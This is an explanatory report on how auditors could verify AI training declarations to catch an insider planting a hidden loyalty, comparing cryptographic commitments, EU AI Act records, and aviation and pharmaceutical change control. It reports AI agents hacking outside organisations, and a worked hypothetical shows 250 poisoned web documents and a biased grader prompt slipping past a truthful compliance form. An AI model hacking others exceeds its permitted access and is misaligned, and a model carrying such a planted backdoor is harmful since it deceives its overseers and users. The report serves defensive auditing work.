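Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would tap the internal network, where servers exchange intermediate numbers. Cankaya prefers the outer links because they carry less traffic and the files that cross them are intelligible to a human reader. Outer taps would help auditors check that a training declaration is complete, since an undeclared dataset copied into the cluster would leave hashes that the company had to explain. They wouldn't reveal data generated inside the cluster.

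Delaying analysis of the records makes it harder for an insider to hide the loyalty, because an auditor in 2030 can search a 2026 dataset with software that didn't exist in 2026. But the system depends on physical security. Cankaya assumes that someone continuously monitors who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. If the chief executive controls the guards and cameras, the auditor can't rely on that monitoring.

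### Who reads what

Whoever opens a declaration has to judge its content as well as its hashes. There are four main ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | Who can read the files | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow with a trusted third party | Nobody outside the company until an agreed event, then the auditor | The third party leaks the files or refuses to release them |
| Reading room at the company | The auditor, on the company's machines | The company watches what the auditor searches for |
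| Secure hardware | An approved program, which gives the auditor only its results | The chip is flawed, or the program looks for the wrong thing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one property | Nobody outside the company | A loyal model's training data also has that property |

Under escrow, the third party could hold the files, or the company could store them encrypted and give the third party only the key. The second option avoids moving some 60 terabytes of pretraining text off site. In either case, someone has to confirm at deposit that the files match the published commitment. Otherwise, the auditor might discover years later that the company had escrowed different files.

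A reading room gives the auditor the most freedom to follow an unexpected lead. Hurel and colleagues led a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that consulted 39 experts on how to make such access safe. They describe three levels of access, and only the highest includes the full training data. They rate showing training data to outsiders as a high risk because it could help someone reproduce the company's methods and because sensitive data could leak by accident. They see a medium risk that it would help an attacker design poisoned data. They call these ratings indicative because the ratings rest largely on expert opinion and a limited public record of incidents.

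The taskforce, which Google supported, recommends controls including machines that block file exports, security screening for auditors, session logs, and credentials that expire automatically. These are sensible protections against a careless or dishonest auditor, but the taskforce didn't set out to protect the auditor from the company. An executive who could read the session logs would learn which names the auditor was searching for, and could end the visit when the credentials expired. An independent party should hold the logs, and the contract should let the auditor return for as long as the company uses the model or its descendants. The taskforce also left out access by regulators, who may have legal powers that a private auditor lacks.

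Secure hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The auditor could send in a program that counts mentions of 100 executives and receive only the counts. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describe this as a highly efficient way to verify a calculation, but only for people prepared to trust the hardware and its operator. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that security features built into AI chips could give the clearest view of how the chips are used, but still have unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Cankaya is more pessimistic about chips that two rivals could both trust, noting that in three decades nuclear arms-control researchers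 managed to build only extremely simple ones. An auditor checking a company doesn't need to guard against a government's chip designers, but does need to know that the executive's staff haven't tampered with the machine.

ZkAudit, a research system that Allen and colleagues describe, reveals the least. In the first stage, the company commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. In the second, the auditor chooses a calculation, such as counting the documents that mention a certain executive. The company returns the answer with a proof that it ran that calculation on the committed data. The auditor learns nothing about the documents beyond that answer.

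That may be enough for a narrow legal rule, but it is a poor way to look for an unknown loyalty. The auditor can't tell whether those 312 documents are ordinary news or instructions to favour the executive, and data that never names the executive would give a count of zero. A series of narrow questions could also reveal much of the dataset, so the company would want to limit their number. According to Allen and colleagues, researchers working on proofs of training are still trying to move beyond toy examples.

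These arrangements work best in combination. Grading instructions, system prompts and fine-tuning data are small and influential enough to justify a reading room. Secure hardware suits searches of pretraining text and private user conversations, provided the auditor can open suspicious passages under stricter rules. Zero-knowledge proofs are most useful for proving a specific fact to people who should never see the data, such as a competitor or a foreign government.

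### Missing files and dishonest agents

If a company loses an encryption key or a salt, or an insider destroys one, nobody can open the published commitment. Cankaya treats a missing file as a failed challenge. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues apply the same rule and insist that the auditor not pick another sample instead. If auditors accepted substitutes, an insider could "lose" the files that contained the loyalty.

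A failed challenge doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because hardware also makes mistakes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip produces a wrong number without reporting a fault. An insider could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of these errors. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious area, then allows more people to inspect the records, beginning with the company's own relevant staff and ending with outsiders reading its code. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the company switch off some of its computers. A company and its auditor should agree on these stages before training, when neither knows which files will go missing.

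The company can reduce the risk of loss and collusion by splitting the key among five organisations so that any three can rebuild it. The key survives if two lose their shares, and two dishonest organisations can't read the files. Three dishonest ones could read everything, and three that refused to cooperate could block an audit, so the chief executive shouldn't choose all five. Even a corrupt escrow agent can't replace a file undetected, because the replacement wouldn't match the commitment. The company should lodge the commitment with several parties, since an agent who held the only copy could replace both it and the file.

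Some data is so sensitive that keeping it creates a risk. Baker and colleagues propose several remedies, including encrypted local storage, keeping data for only a few days, and letting its owners hold it and submit it on request. For example, a hospital that had licensed records for training could keep the copy that an auditor would later compare with the manifest, which would make it harder for a company executive to destroy that copy. Keeping data for only a few days works badly for investigating hidden loyalties, because a company may not discover one until months after release. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could pick a random sample from a list of hashes, and the company would keep only those items. The sample would show whether the data was broadly as declared, but if someone had inserted only 250 documents, the company would probably discard all of them.

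Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues face a similar problem with weights. If the company keeps only the weights from the latest 100 steps, the auditor has to choose and check samples before the company deletes the weights they depend on. To check after the run, the auditor would need either the weights from every step or an exact replay from saved checkpoints.

### When the cryptography gets old

A declaration may need to last for decades, longer than some cryptographic methods stay secure. If someone breaks a signature method in 2035, they could forge an attestation and date it 2026. If someone learns to create two files with the same SHA-256 hash, as is already possible with MD5, an insider could commit to one file and later swap in the other. Commitments made before anyone knew how to do this would still be sound, but the auditor would need independent evidence of their date.

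On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* describes no immediate threat to the public. It excludes from the findings the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, which both companies plan to adopt in the first half of 2027. The statement names no algorithms, so a company can't tell from it whether the hashes and signatures in its declarations are affected.

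The risk that a hash algorithm will be broken is a good reason to allow re-commitment, in which the company commits to the same files again under a new algorithm. A program reads each file once, confirms that it matches the old hash and calculates the new one. At one gigabyte per second, 60 terabytes of text would take about 17 hours. The new commitment should also cover the old commitment and the evidence of its date. The auditor has to supervise, because an insider could otherwise use the change to replace a file. The company also has to finish before the old algorithm is broken, because a match proves little after that.

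The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses two hash functions. It uses Poseidon for the company's own records because it takes little computation to check inside a zero-knowledge proof, and SHA-256 for the network tap because it is fast enough. They note that other functions could replace Poseidon. A declaration should therefore name the algorithm beside every hash and signature, so that a company can replace an algorithm without redesigning the whole record.

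Re-commitment can't restore secrecy. If a thief copies an encrypted dataset in 2026 and someone breaks the encryption in 2032, the thief can read the dataset no matter what the company has since done to its own copy. This is another reason to keep the encrypted files inside the company and give outsiders only commitments and shares of the key.

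## What the EU AI Act already makes developers document

A company can decline to join any of these schemes, but it can't put a general-purpose AI model on the European Union market without documenting some of its training. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of these models, which can perform many different tasks, to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation must contain at least what *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law firm WSGR (2026) summarises these duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity.

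The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to that article.

Most of the detail is in two documents from July 2025. Companies must use the Commission's template for the public summary. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Companies that follow both documents produce four kinds of record, the last two only for models with systemic risk.

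| Record | Who receives it | When | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request, and companies that build on the model, which get a shorter version | Ready when the model goes on the EU market | 10 years from that date |
| Public summary of training content | Anyone | By the time the model goes on the market, with updates every six months, or sooner, if further training requires them | The template sets no period but asks for links to earlier versions |
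| Safety and Security Model Report | The AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report | At least 10 years for the supporting technical descriptions |
| Serious incident reports | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Usually 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | At least 5 years |

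None of these records has to exist before training starts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) asks companies to ensure the documentation's integrity and protect it from "unintended alterations". But companies don't have to file a hash of it with anyone, so an executive who deliberately altered it might leave no trace.

### Ten per cent of the domains

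The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training. A company that scraped web pages itself lists the top 10 per cent of all the domain names it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The company also names its crawlers, describes the kinds of site they visited and gives the dates of collection.

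If a large company scraped 20 million domains, it would list only 2 million of them. A copyright holder can ask whether the company used an unlisted domain, and the Commission recommends answering, but the company doesn't have to.

The rules for other sources are looser. A company must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, such as text or images, used in training. If the public text datasets came to 5 trillion tokens, one of 150 billion could go unnamed. For data licensed from copyright holders, the company has to disclose only that it has licences and what types of content they cover. It must place the total amount of text in one of three bands, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens, but doesn't have to disclose the data mix.

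The template is more helpful on synthetic data. The company must name any model on the market whose outputs it trained on and give information about any others, including its own unreleased models. This requirement covers AI feedback in reinforcement learning as well as text, so the summary might identify the model behind an AI grader, but it wouldn't include the grader's instructions. The template excludes models that only cleaned or enriched data, so an auditor might not learn which model filtered the text.

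In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described companies' disclosures as vague. Even a perfect summary would omit nearly everything a document-level manifest contains.

### Two thousand words on training

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the code's Transparency chapter, covers training in more detail. It has fields for the main stages of training, what the model is "designed to optimise for", the reasons for key design choices, and how the company obtained, selected and cleaned its data. The recommended lengths of the training and data fields total 2,000 words. The AI Office can also ask for the amount of data and computation, each to two significant figures, and the training time in days.

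For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also requires the Model Report to include two things an auditor would want: the system prompt and a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. The report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which would help an auditor trace a model's ancestry. The report's description of the training method and data can remain "high-level".

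The chapter also covers possible insider threats, including senior management, researchers, infiltrators and AI models. Companies must run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, train staff to report suspicious behaviour, and periodically test the integrity of personnel. To reduce the risk of sabotage, they must check training data for signs of tampering or achieve the same aim another way.

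That last duty comes closest to a search for insertions, but the chapter doesn't specify how much data to check or what to look for. The company does the checking itself, and the Model Report describes the company's security measures but doesn't include the data it checked. An executive who planted a loyalty in the model could approve a weak check. The chapter requires independent security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate, and it exempts a model from all these security duties if anyone can download a more capable one.

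Outside evaluators may have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty. The chapter requires independent evaluation in most cases and provides for evaluators to receive relevant training data "as appropriate". But their job is to assess systemic risks. Every company must consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is only one of the further examples that companies draw on when listing possible risks. An evaluator who suspected a secret loyalty could argue that it belonged under manipulation or loss of control, but the chapter contains no instruction to look for one.

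### A truthful form for a compromised model

A hypothetical company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. An insider has posted 250 documents on 250 small websites, after checking that each would pass the company's filters, and the crawler has collected them. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made models output gibberish, though planting a loyalty may take more. The insider has also added a sentence to the AI grader's prompt that gives a 2 per cent bonus to answers favouring the chief executive's policy proposals. A compliance officer fills in the form without knowing about the planted documents or the change to the prompt.

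| Field | Answer | Why it is true and reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Web crawling, public datasets, user data, synthetic data | The crawler did collect the planted documents |
| How the company obtained and selected data | "Our crawler collected public pages, and a classifier kept those of good quality." | The classifier approved all 250 |
| Number of data points | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | The rounding covers a range of a trillion tokens, and the documents contain about 420,000 |
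| Data curation | "We removed duplicates, advertising and spam." | The documents are none of these |
| Unsuitable sources | "We screened for illegal content, and staff read 10,000 random documents." | The sample had about a 0.02% chance of including a planted document |
| Identifiable biases | "We compared the coverage of languages, regions and demographic groups." | The comparison didn't cover individual executives |
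| Training process | "After pretraining and fine-tuning, we used reinforcement learning with an AI grader that scored correctness and helpfulness." | The grader did score both, and the bonus is one sentence in a long prompt |
| Decision rationale | "An AI grader costs less than human raters." | This explains the choice of a grader, not its instructions |
| Computation | 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations | The planted documents account for about 10¹⁸ |
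| Model authenticity | The web address of the service | Customers at that address do receive this model |

The public summary would be accurate too, because all 250 websites would fall outside the top 10 per cent. The Model Report could include a harmless system prompt and a specification that calls for the impartiality on policy that everyone else at the company sincerely wants. It would also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but these would almost certainly miss a behaviour with a rare trigger.

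The answers would be harder to defend if the chief executive had ordered the bonus and then approved the form. Omitting the bonus from a field about what the model is designed to optimise for could count as misleading the regulator. The law therefore has some deterrent value, but someone would first have to find the sentence in the grader's prompt.

### What an auditor would still need

In this table, "required" includes duties that apply only to companies that follow the voluntary code.

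| Artifact | Status | Closest EU duty |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each training document | Absent | Names of the largest domains and public datasets |
| Filters, with versions and thresholds | Partly required | A general description of data processing |
| Teacher models and their prompts | Partly required | Names or descriptions of the models, without prompts or hashes |
| Reward models and AI graders | Partly required | A general account of what training optimises for, and information on models that gave AI feedback |
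| Reinforcement-learning environments and rollouts | Absent | A general description of the main training stages |
| System prompt at release | Required | The text, in the Model Report |
| Later system prompts | Partly required | An updated report, if the change materially weakens the case that the model is safe or a six-monthly update falls due |
| Prompts used in training | Absent | None |
| Model specification | Required | Principles, priorities and topics to refuse, in the Model Report |
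| Hash of the released weights | Partly required | Evidence of authenticity "where available", such as a hash if the company distributes the weights |
| Checkpoints from training | Absent | An internal register of where the company stores weights, with no duty to keep old ones |
| Code versions | Absent | None, though the Commission can request source code |
| Computing power used by each run | Partly required | One total for the model |

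An auditor with only these records would be close to the lowest AI Assurance Level, at which the auditor relies on the company's own statements. But the duties place very little burden on researchers, who can change data, rewards and environments freely and describe the result afterwards.

The gaps make sense given who the records are for. The European Commission's notice says the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, and mentions privacy, discrimination, scientific research and competition. A newspaper publisher mainly needs to know whether a company scraped its website, so a list of domains is useful even if it doesn't identify any articles. The Commission kept the summary less than "technically detailed" to protect trade secrets. The AI Office will check that a company has completed the template properly, but not whether it trained on a particular work.

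Companies that build on a model need to know what it can do and how to connect it to their products. They don't need the grader's prompt, and they don't get the form's description of the training process. Regulators can see more, but the form's designers intended it to give a general picture of the model, not to provide evidence that would expose a dishonest developer.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require published safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither requires a record of individual training documents, rewards or checkpoints. SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders, but a chief executive may be able to authorise the modification.

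### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains two of the Commission's powers. Article 91 lets it request information, and companies can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if those answers are insufficient or the Act's Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk. The Office can appoint experts from the panel and demand access to the model, including source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

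If the AI Office suspects that someone inserted a hidden loyalty into a model, requesting information could be more useful than evaluating the model, because tests of a finished model often miss hidden loyalties. The Transparency chapter lets the office request the items on the form and any additional information it needs for its tasks. The office could ask the imaginary company for every version of the grader's prompt and test each one by swapping names in the answers. It would have to justify the request, and the company might have kept only the current version. Without a hash recorded earlier, the office also couldn't be sure that the prompt it received was the original.

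A colleague of the insider might provide the first lead. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure Whistleblower Tool for people who work with AI providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, and that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That is a small team for reading training records, so it would need to know where to look.

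The Commission has begun to use its powers, though no report mentions tampering with training. According to the certification company Nemko, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in September 2026 that it had asked some leading developers, whom she did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

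As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies and said it had only sent requests for information. Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These cases may settle whether the Act's exemption for research puts the companies' internal testing out of the Commission's reach, as some lawyers argue. If so, a company might be able to keep a model for internal research without documenting it, and a secret loyalty planted in that model could reach the market through a later model whose own records were accurate.

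Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annex XI as technology develops, so it could require a dated commitment to the training data, code and grader prompts without a new law. The code of practice warns that information about the causes of a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, and tells companies to start keeping track beforehand. Records that could expose an insertion may be lost in the same way, which is a reason to require the commitment in advance.

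## Aircraft software and medicines: declaring a process that is allowed to change

The EU's rules let an AI company describe its training after the training is finished. Makers of aircraft software and medicines have to write down how they will make a product, keep records of whether they followed that plan, and use a set procedure to change it. An AI company could use the same approach to commit to a training process and still be able to change it.

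### One change to a fuel display

DO-178C is the main standard that developers follow to show aviation authorities that an aircraft's software is safe. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent, ED-12C. The standard grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. It requires more evidence for software whose failure would be more serious.

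Developers give each version of every requirement, source file, test and finished program its own label. At chosen points they fix a set of these versions as a baseline. *Software Configuration Management Process*, a bilingual copy of the standard's chapter, describes baselines as the basis for controlling these items and tracing how they relate. Nobody may edit a baseline, so developers make changes by creating a new one and recording how it differs from the last.

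Two indexes accompany the software. The Software Configuration Index lists the exact version of every file in the product, with instructions for building the program and a way to check that a copy is intact. The Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index lists the compilers, test tools, operating systems and computers that the developers used. With both, another engineer should be able to rebuild the program years later. A training declaration needs a counterpart to each, since even changing a software version can alter the weights.

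DO-178C also sorts records into two control categories. Control category 1 requires baselines, problem reports and a formal review of every change, and it always applies to the finished program. Control category 2 covers records such as test results, which developers must label, protect from unauthorised changes and keep, but can revise without a problem report. An AI company could similarly control grader prompts strictly and notes from experiments more lightly.

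Suppose a test pilot notices that a fuel display freezes for two seconds when the aircraft switches sensors. The software is at baseline 12.

1. An engineer files a problem report that names baseline 12 and describes the fault.
2. Another engineer works out what a repair would affect, and finds one requirement, two source files and six tests.
3. A change control board approves the repair and its scope.
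4. A programmer edits copies of the two files, and a colleague reviews them against the revised requirement.
5. The team rebuilds the program with the tools listed in the environment index and repeats the affected tests.
6. The configuration manager updates the index, issues baseline 13 and closes the report. Baseline 12 stays in the archive.

Anyone who compares the two baselines should find only the differences that the report explains. If a third source file has changed, somebody has to account for it. An insider who wanted to hide a change would have to slip it into a legitimate repair without the reviewer noticing, or invent a fault and persuade the board to approve the fix. But the board and the reviewer both work for the company, and the standard is designed to catch mistakes. Separate aviation security standards cover deliberate tampering.

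### Trained models in the cockpit

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee that is writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, acknowledges that humans can't directly understand a model's design or trace it to what the system needs to do. The draft standard therefore adds controls on how developers produce a model, while DO-178C still governs the software that runs it.

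The draft divides the work into two phases. In the first, developers manage the data, then train and test the model. In the second, they write a precise description of the trained model and use it to build the version that will fly. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that this description records the model's design and final configuration, and that the deployed model has to preserve the behaviour developers tested. The description leaves out training details such as the learning rate. It can help an auditor check that the deployed model is the one the company trained, but to learn what shaped that model, the auditor has to look at the records from the first phase.

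Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA tried the draft on a small network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. The network takes 25 readings, half a second apart, of 14 flight measurements such as speed and engine power. Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, required an average error below 3 per cent of the maximum take-off weight on data the model hadn't trained on. They also required the deployed model to give exactly the same outputs as the trained one.

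The team stored the trained parameters in a separate file from the program so that they could retrain the model, a common kind of change, without redoing the records for the code. As a result, somebody could also change the model's behaviour by replacing that one file, without changing any code. DO-178C requires developers to manage such a file as a separate item. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) also puts datasets under version control alongside models, as part of the baseline.

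The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, evidence that the data is of good quality and represents real operations, and configuration control. Its reason is that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A training declaration rests on similar reasoning, though EASA is concerned with accidents rather than hidden loyalties.

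None of these rules is final. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, as of September 2026, EASA had yet to publish its responses and was planning a second proposal for particular areas of aviation. A separate EASA concept paper, opened for comment in June, extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning. The joint committee had hoped to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after receiving about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. In October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

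The first edition of ED-324 will also be narrow. The August 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, and only functions up to Level C. It left out information security. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027. A language model trained with reinforcement learning would fall outside the standard, so aviation can offer AI companies a method for controlling changes but not yet a tested way to certify models like theirs.

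### The master record and the batch record

Medicine makers repeat the same process many times, and US regulations require a separate record for each repetition. *Master production and control records*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), also requires a master record for each product and batch size. The master record lists every component with its weight or measure, gives complete manufacturing instructions and describes the tests. One person prepares it and signs it by hand, and a second person independently checks and signs it. The amounts of components may vary within reason if the manufacturer justifies the variation in the master record.

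Each time the manufacturer makes the product, it starts a batch record with an accurate copy of the master record. eCFR's *Batch production and control records* requires staff to add the dates, the equipment, the identity and weight of the components, the test results, and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step. The batch record therefore documents how staff carried out the process described in the master record. A training declaration likewise needs both a plan and a log, because an auditor must compare the two to find departures from the plan.

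Staff do depart from the plan, and the rules allow for it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires them to document each step as they perform it, and to record and justify any deviation. The manufacturer's quality control unit must approve any change to the procedure itself, and must review the records before the company releases a batch. Under eCFR's *Production record review*, the company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the medicine has already shipped, and extend the investigation to other batches and products that the fault may have affected. For an AI company, that would include investigating other models trained with the same data pipeline or grader.

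The regulations also require manufacturers to calculate each batch's yield as a percentage of its theoretical yield. If 100 kilograms of powder goes into tablets of half a gram, the theoretical yield is 200,000 tablets. Some powder always sticks to the machines, so the master record might set a permitted range of 95 to 101 per cent. A batch of 186,000 tablets, or 93 per cent, would need an investigation. A batch of 204,000, or 102 per cent, would also need one, because it contains more tablets than the ingredients should have made. The tablets may be too light, or somebody may have added something. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculation of yield* requires one person to calculate the yield and a second to verify it.

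The right range depends on the process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* that makers of skin patches waste more material than other manufacturers, but it expects the amount to stay fairly consistent from batch to batch. Waste above the normal level may need an explanation.

The same document contains two rulings that would suit AI auditors. The first is that a printed chromatogram, the graph from a common chemical test, is not a complete record, because it generally omits the instrument's settings and the log of who changed what, so the manufacturer has to keep the electronic original. A graph of a model's loss during training is incomplete in the same way. The second is that if the FDA can't inspect a record, it doesn't count that record as evidence of compliance. It had found companies keeping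 details of discrepancies only in human resources files, which the companies considered largely exempt from inspection. An AI company could similarly put its explanation for an odd training step in a confidential legal file and ask the auditor to trust it, so the contract should forbid this.

### Backdated tests at Ranbaxy

A company can complete all the required paperwork and still lie in it. In May 2013, the US Department of Justice announced that the American subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic medicines, had pleaded guilty to felony charges that included making false statements to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $500 million in total.

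Some of the false statements concerned stability tests, which show whether a medicine stays effective on the shelf. A manufacturer tests samples from the same batch at intervals of several months. Ranbaxy did some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported, and did others on the same day or within a few days of each other. Anyone who read only its reports to the FDA would have seen tests that appeared properly spaced.

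The case began when Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, contacted the FDA in 2005. He had examined the company's data at his boss's request, found widespread fabrication, and left. Inspections and a criminal investigation followed, and Thakur later received about $48.6 million from the settlement. The detailed rules gave investigators something definite to check, but the paperwork alone hadn't exposed the fraud. An AI company's staff likewise need a way to reach the auditor without going through management.

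Commitments would have made this fraud harder. If Ranbaxy had been required to submit a hash of each result to an outsider on the day of the test, it couldn't have produced a result in September and dated it March. It could still have invented a result in March and submitted its hash, so an auditor would also have needed other evidence, such as the instrument's files.

### Approving changes in advance

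Makers of medical devices that use AI face a problem closer to an AI developer's, because they want to retrain their devices. A significant change to an approved device may require a new application to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

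A plan has three parts, shown here for an invented program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer wants to make | Retraining on images from two new types of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and release each update | Use scans labelled by three specialists, and release the update only if it finds at least 95% of strokes in a separate test set |
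| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the protocol controls the risks | The update may do worse on older scanners, so the test set includes them |

If the retrained program finds only 93 per cent of strokes, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA. The guidance recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, which keeps a company from asking for permission to improve its product however it likes.

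Drafting a range for AI training needs the same care. A clause that allowed "a short corrective stage if needed" would be too loose. Under the FDA's approach, the company would have to specify what kind of fault justified the stage, where the data would come from, how much data it could use, and what tests the result had to pass.

The impact assessment is worth copying because it considers the combined effect of changes, which seems to have caused the problems with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

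### A master record for a training run

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Before the run, it writes a master training record and gives the auditor its hash. One employee prepares the record, and another, who reports to a different manager, checks and signs it. Part of it might look like this:

| Item | Plan | Change that needs only a log entry |
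|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | Those in the manifest | None |
| Share of computer code | 20% | Between 15% and 25% |
| Times the model sees one document | 2 | Up to 4 |
| Learning rate | A declared schedule | Within 10% of the schedule |
| Restarts after a fault | As needed | Any, if the saved and loaded checkpoints have the same hash |
| Reward signals | Correctness, helpfulness and safety, with declared weights | None |

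The permitted range for the share of computer code applies only to documents already in the manifest. Otherwise, an insider could add new text and describe it as a change in proportions. The limit on repetitions stops someone from using the range to show the model a few favourable documents hundreds of times. The company should measure each range from the original plan, not from the latest value, or an insider could move a setting far from the plan in small steps.

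During the run, the training program writes a run record, the counterpart of the batch record. Four of its entries might be:

| Point in training | What happened | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, step 210,000 | Researchers raised the share of code from 20% to 23% | Log the old and new values |
| Pretraining, step 264,310 | A chip failed, and training restarted from step 264,000 | Log both hashes and the 310 repeated steps |
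| Pretraining, step 301,500 | The learning rate was 14% above the schedule for 40 steps | Record a deviation, find the cause and check the model before and after |
| Reinforcement learning, step 400 | Researchers wanted to reward shorter answers | Amend the master record, get a second signature and notify the auditor before using the signal |

The change to the data mix takes the researcher no time because the program logs it. The new reward signal takes longer because the researcher has to describe it, give its weight and explain why the model needs it, and a colleague has to read the code and the grader's prompt. The company can start using the new version once it has sent the auditor a hash of it. Training can continue before the auditor approves the signal, but the auditor can test the signal by swapping names in the answers and can withhold the attestation until those tests are finished.

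Notifying the auditor matters most when the request comes from the chief executive, because everyone who could give the second signature ultimately works for the chief executive. An executive might still persuade two employees to sign, but the auditor would then have a dated copy of the altered grader. That would leave those involved in a much worse position than if they had quietly edited a file.

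The company can also adapt the yield calculation. At 20 million tokens per step, the planned 10 trillion tokens take 500,000 steps. Suppose the storage system, which keeps its own count, reports that it sent 10,006.7 billion tokens to the training program. The 310 repeated steps account for 6.2 billion of the excess:

10,006.7 − 10,000 − 6.2 = 0.5 billion tokens

The remaining 0.5 billion tokens would fill 25 steps. They are only 0.005 per cent of the total, but about 1,200 times the amount of text used to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A tablet maker would ignore a discrepancy of 0.005 per cent because some powder sticks to the machines. Training doesn't lose tokens that way, so the permitted discrepancy should be zero once the company has listed every repeated and skipped batch. The cause might well be a counting error, which the company could confirm by comparing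 the hashes of individual batches with the plan.

Computing power needs a wider margin. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this run needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the total is about 4.2 million chip-hours. Chips slow down, wait for each other and fail, so the actual figure might differ by several per cent. Even a 1 per cent margin would be 42,000 chip-hours, so only the token count is precise enough to help detect a small insertion.

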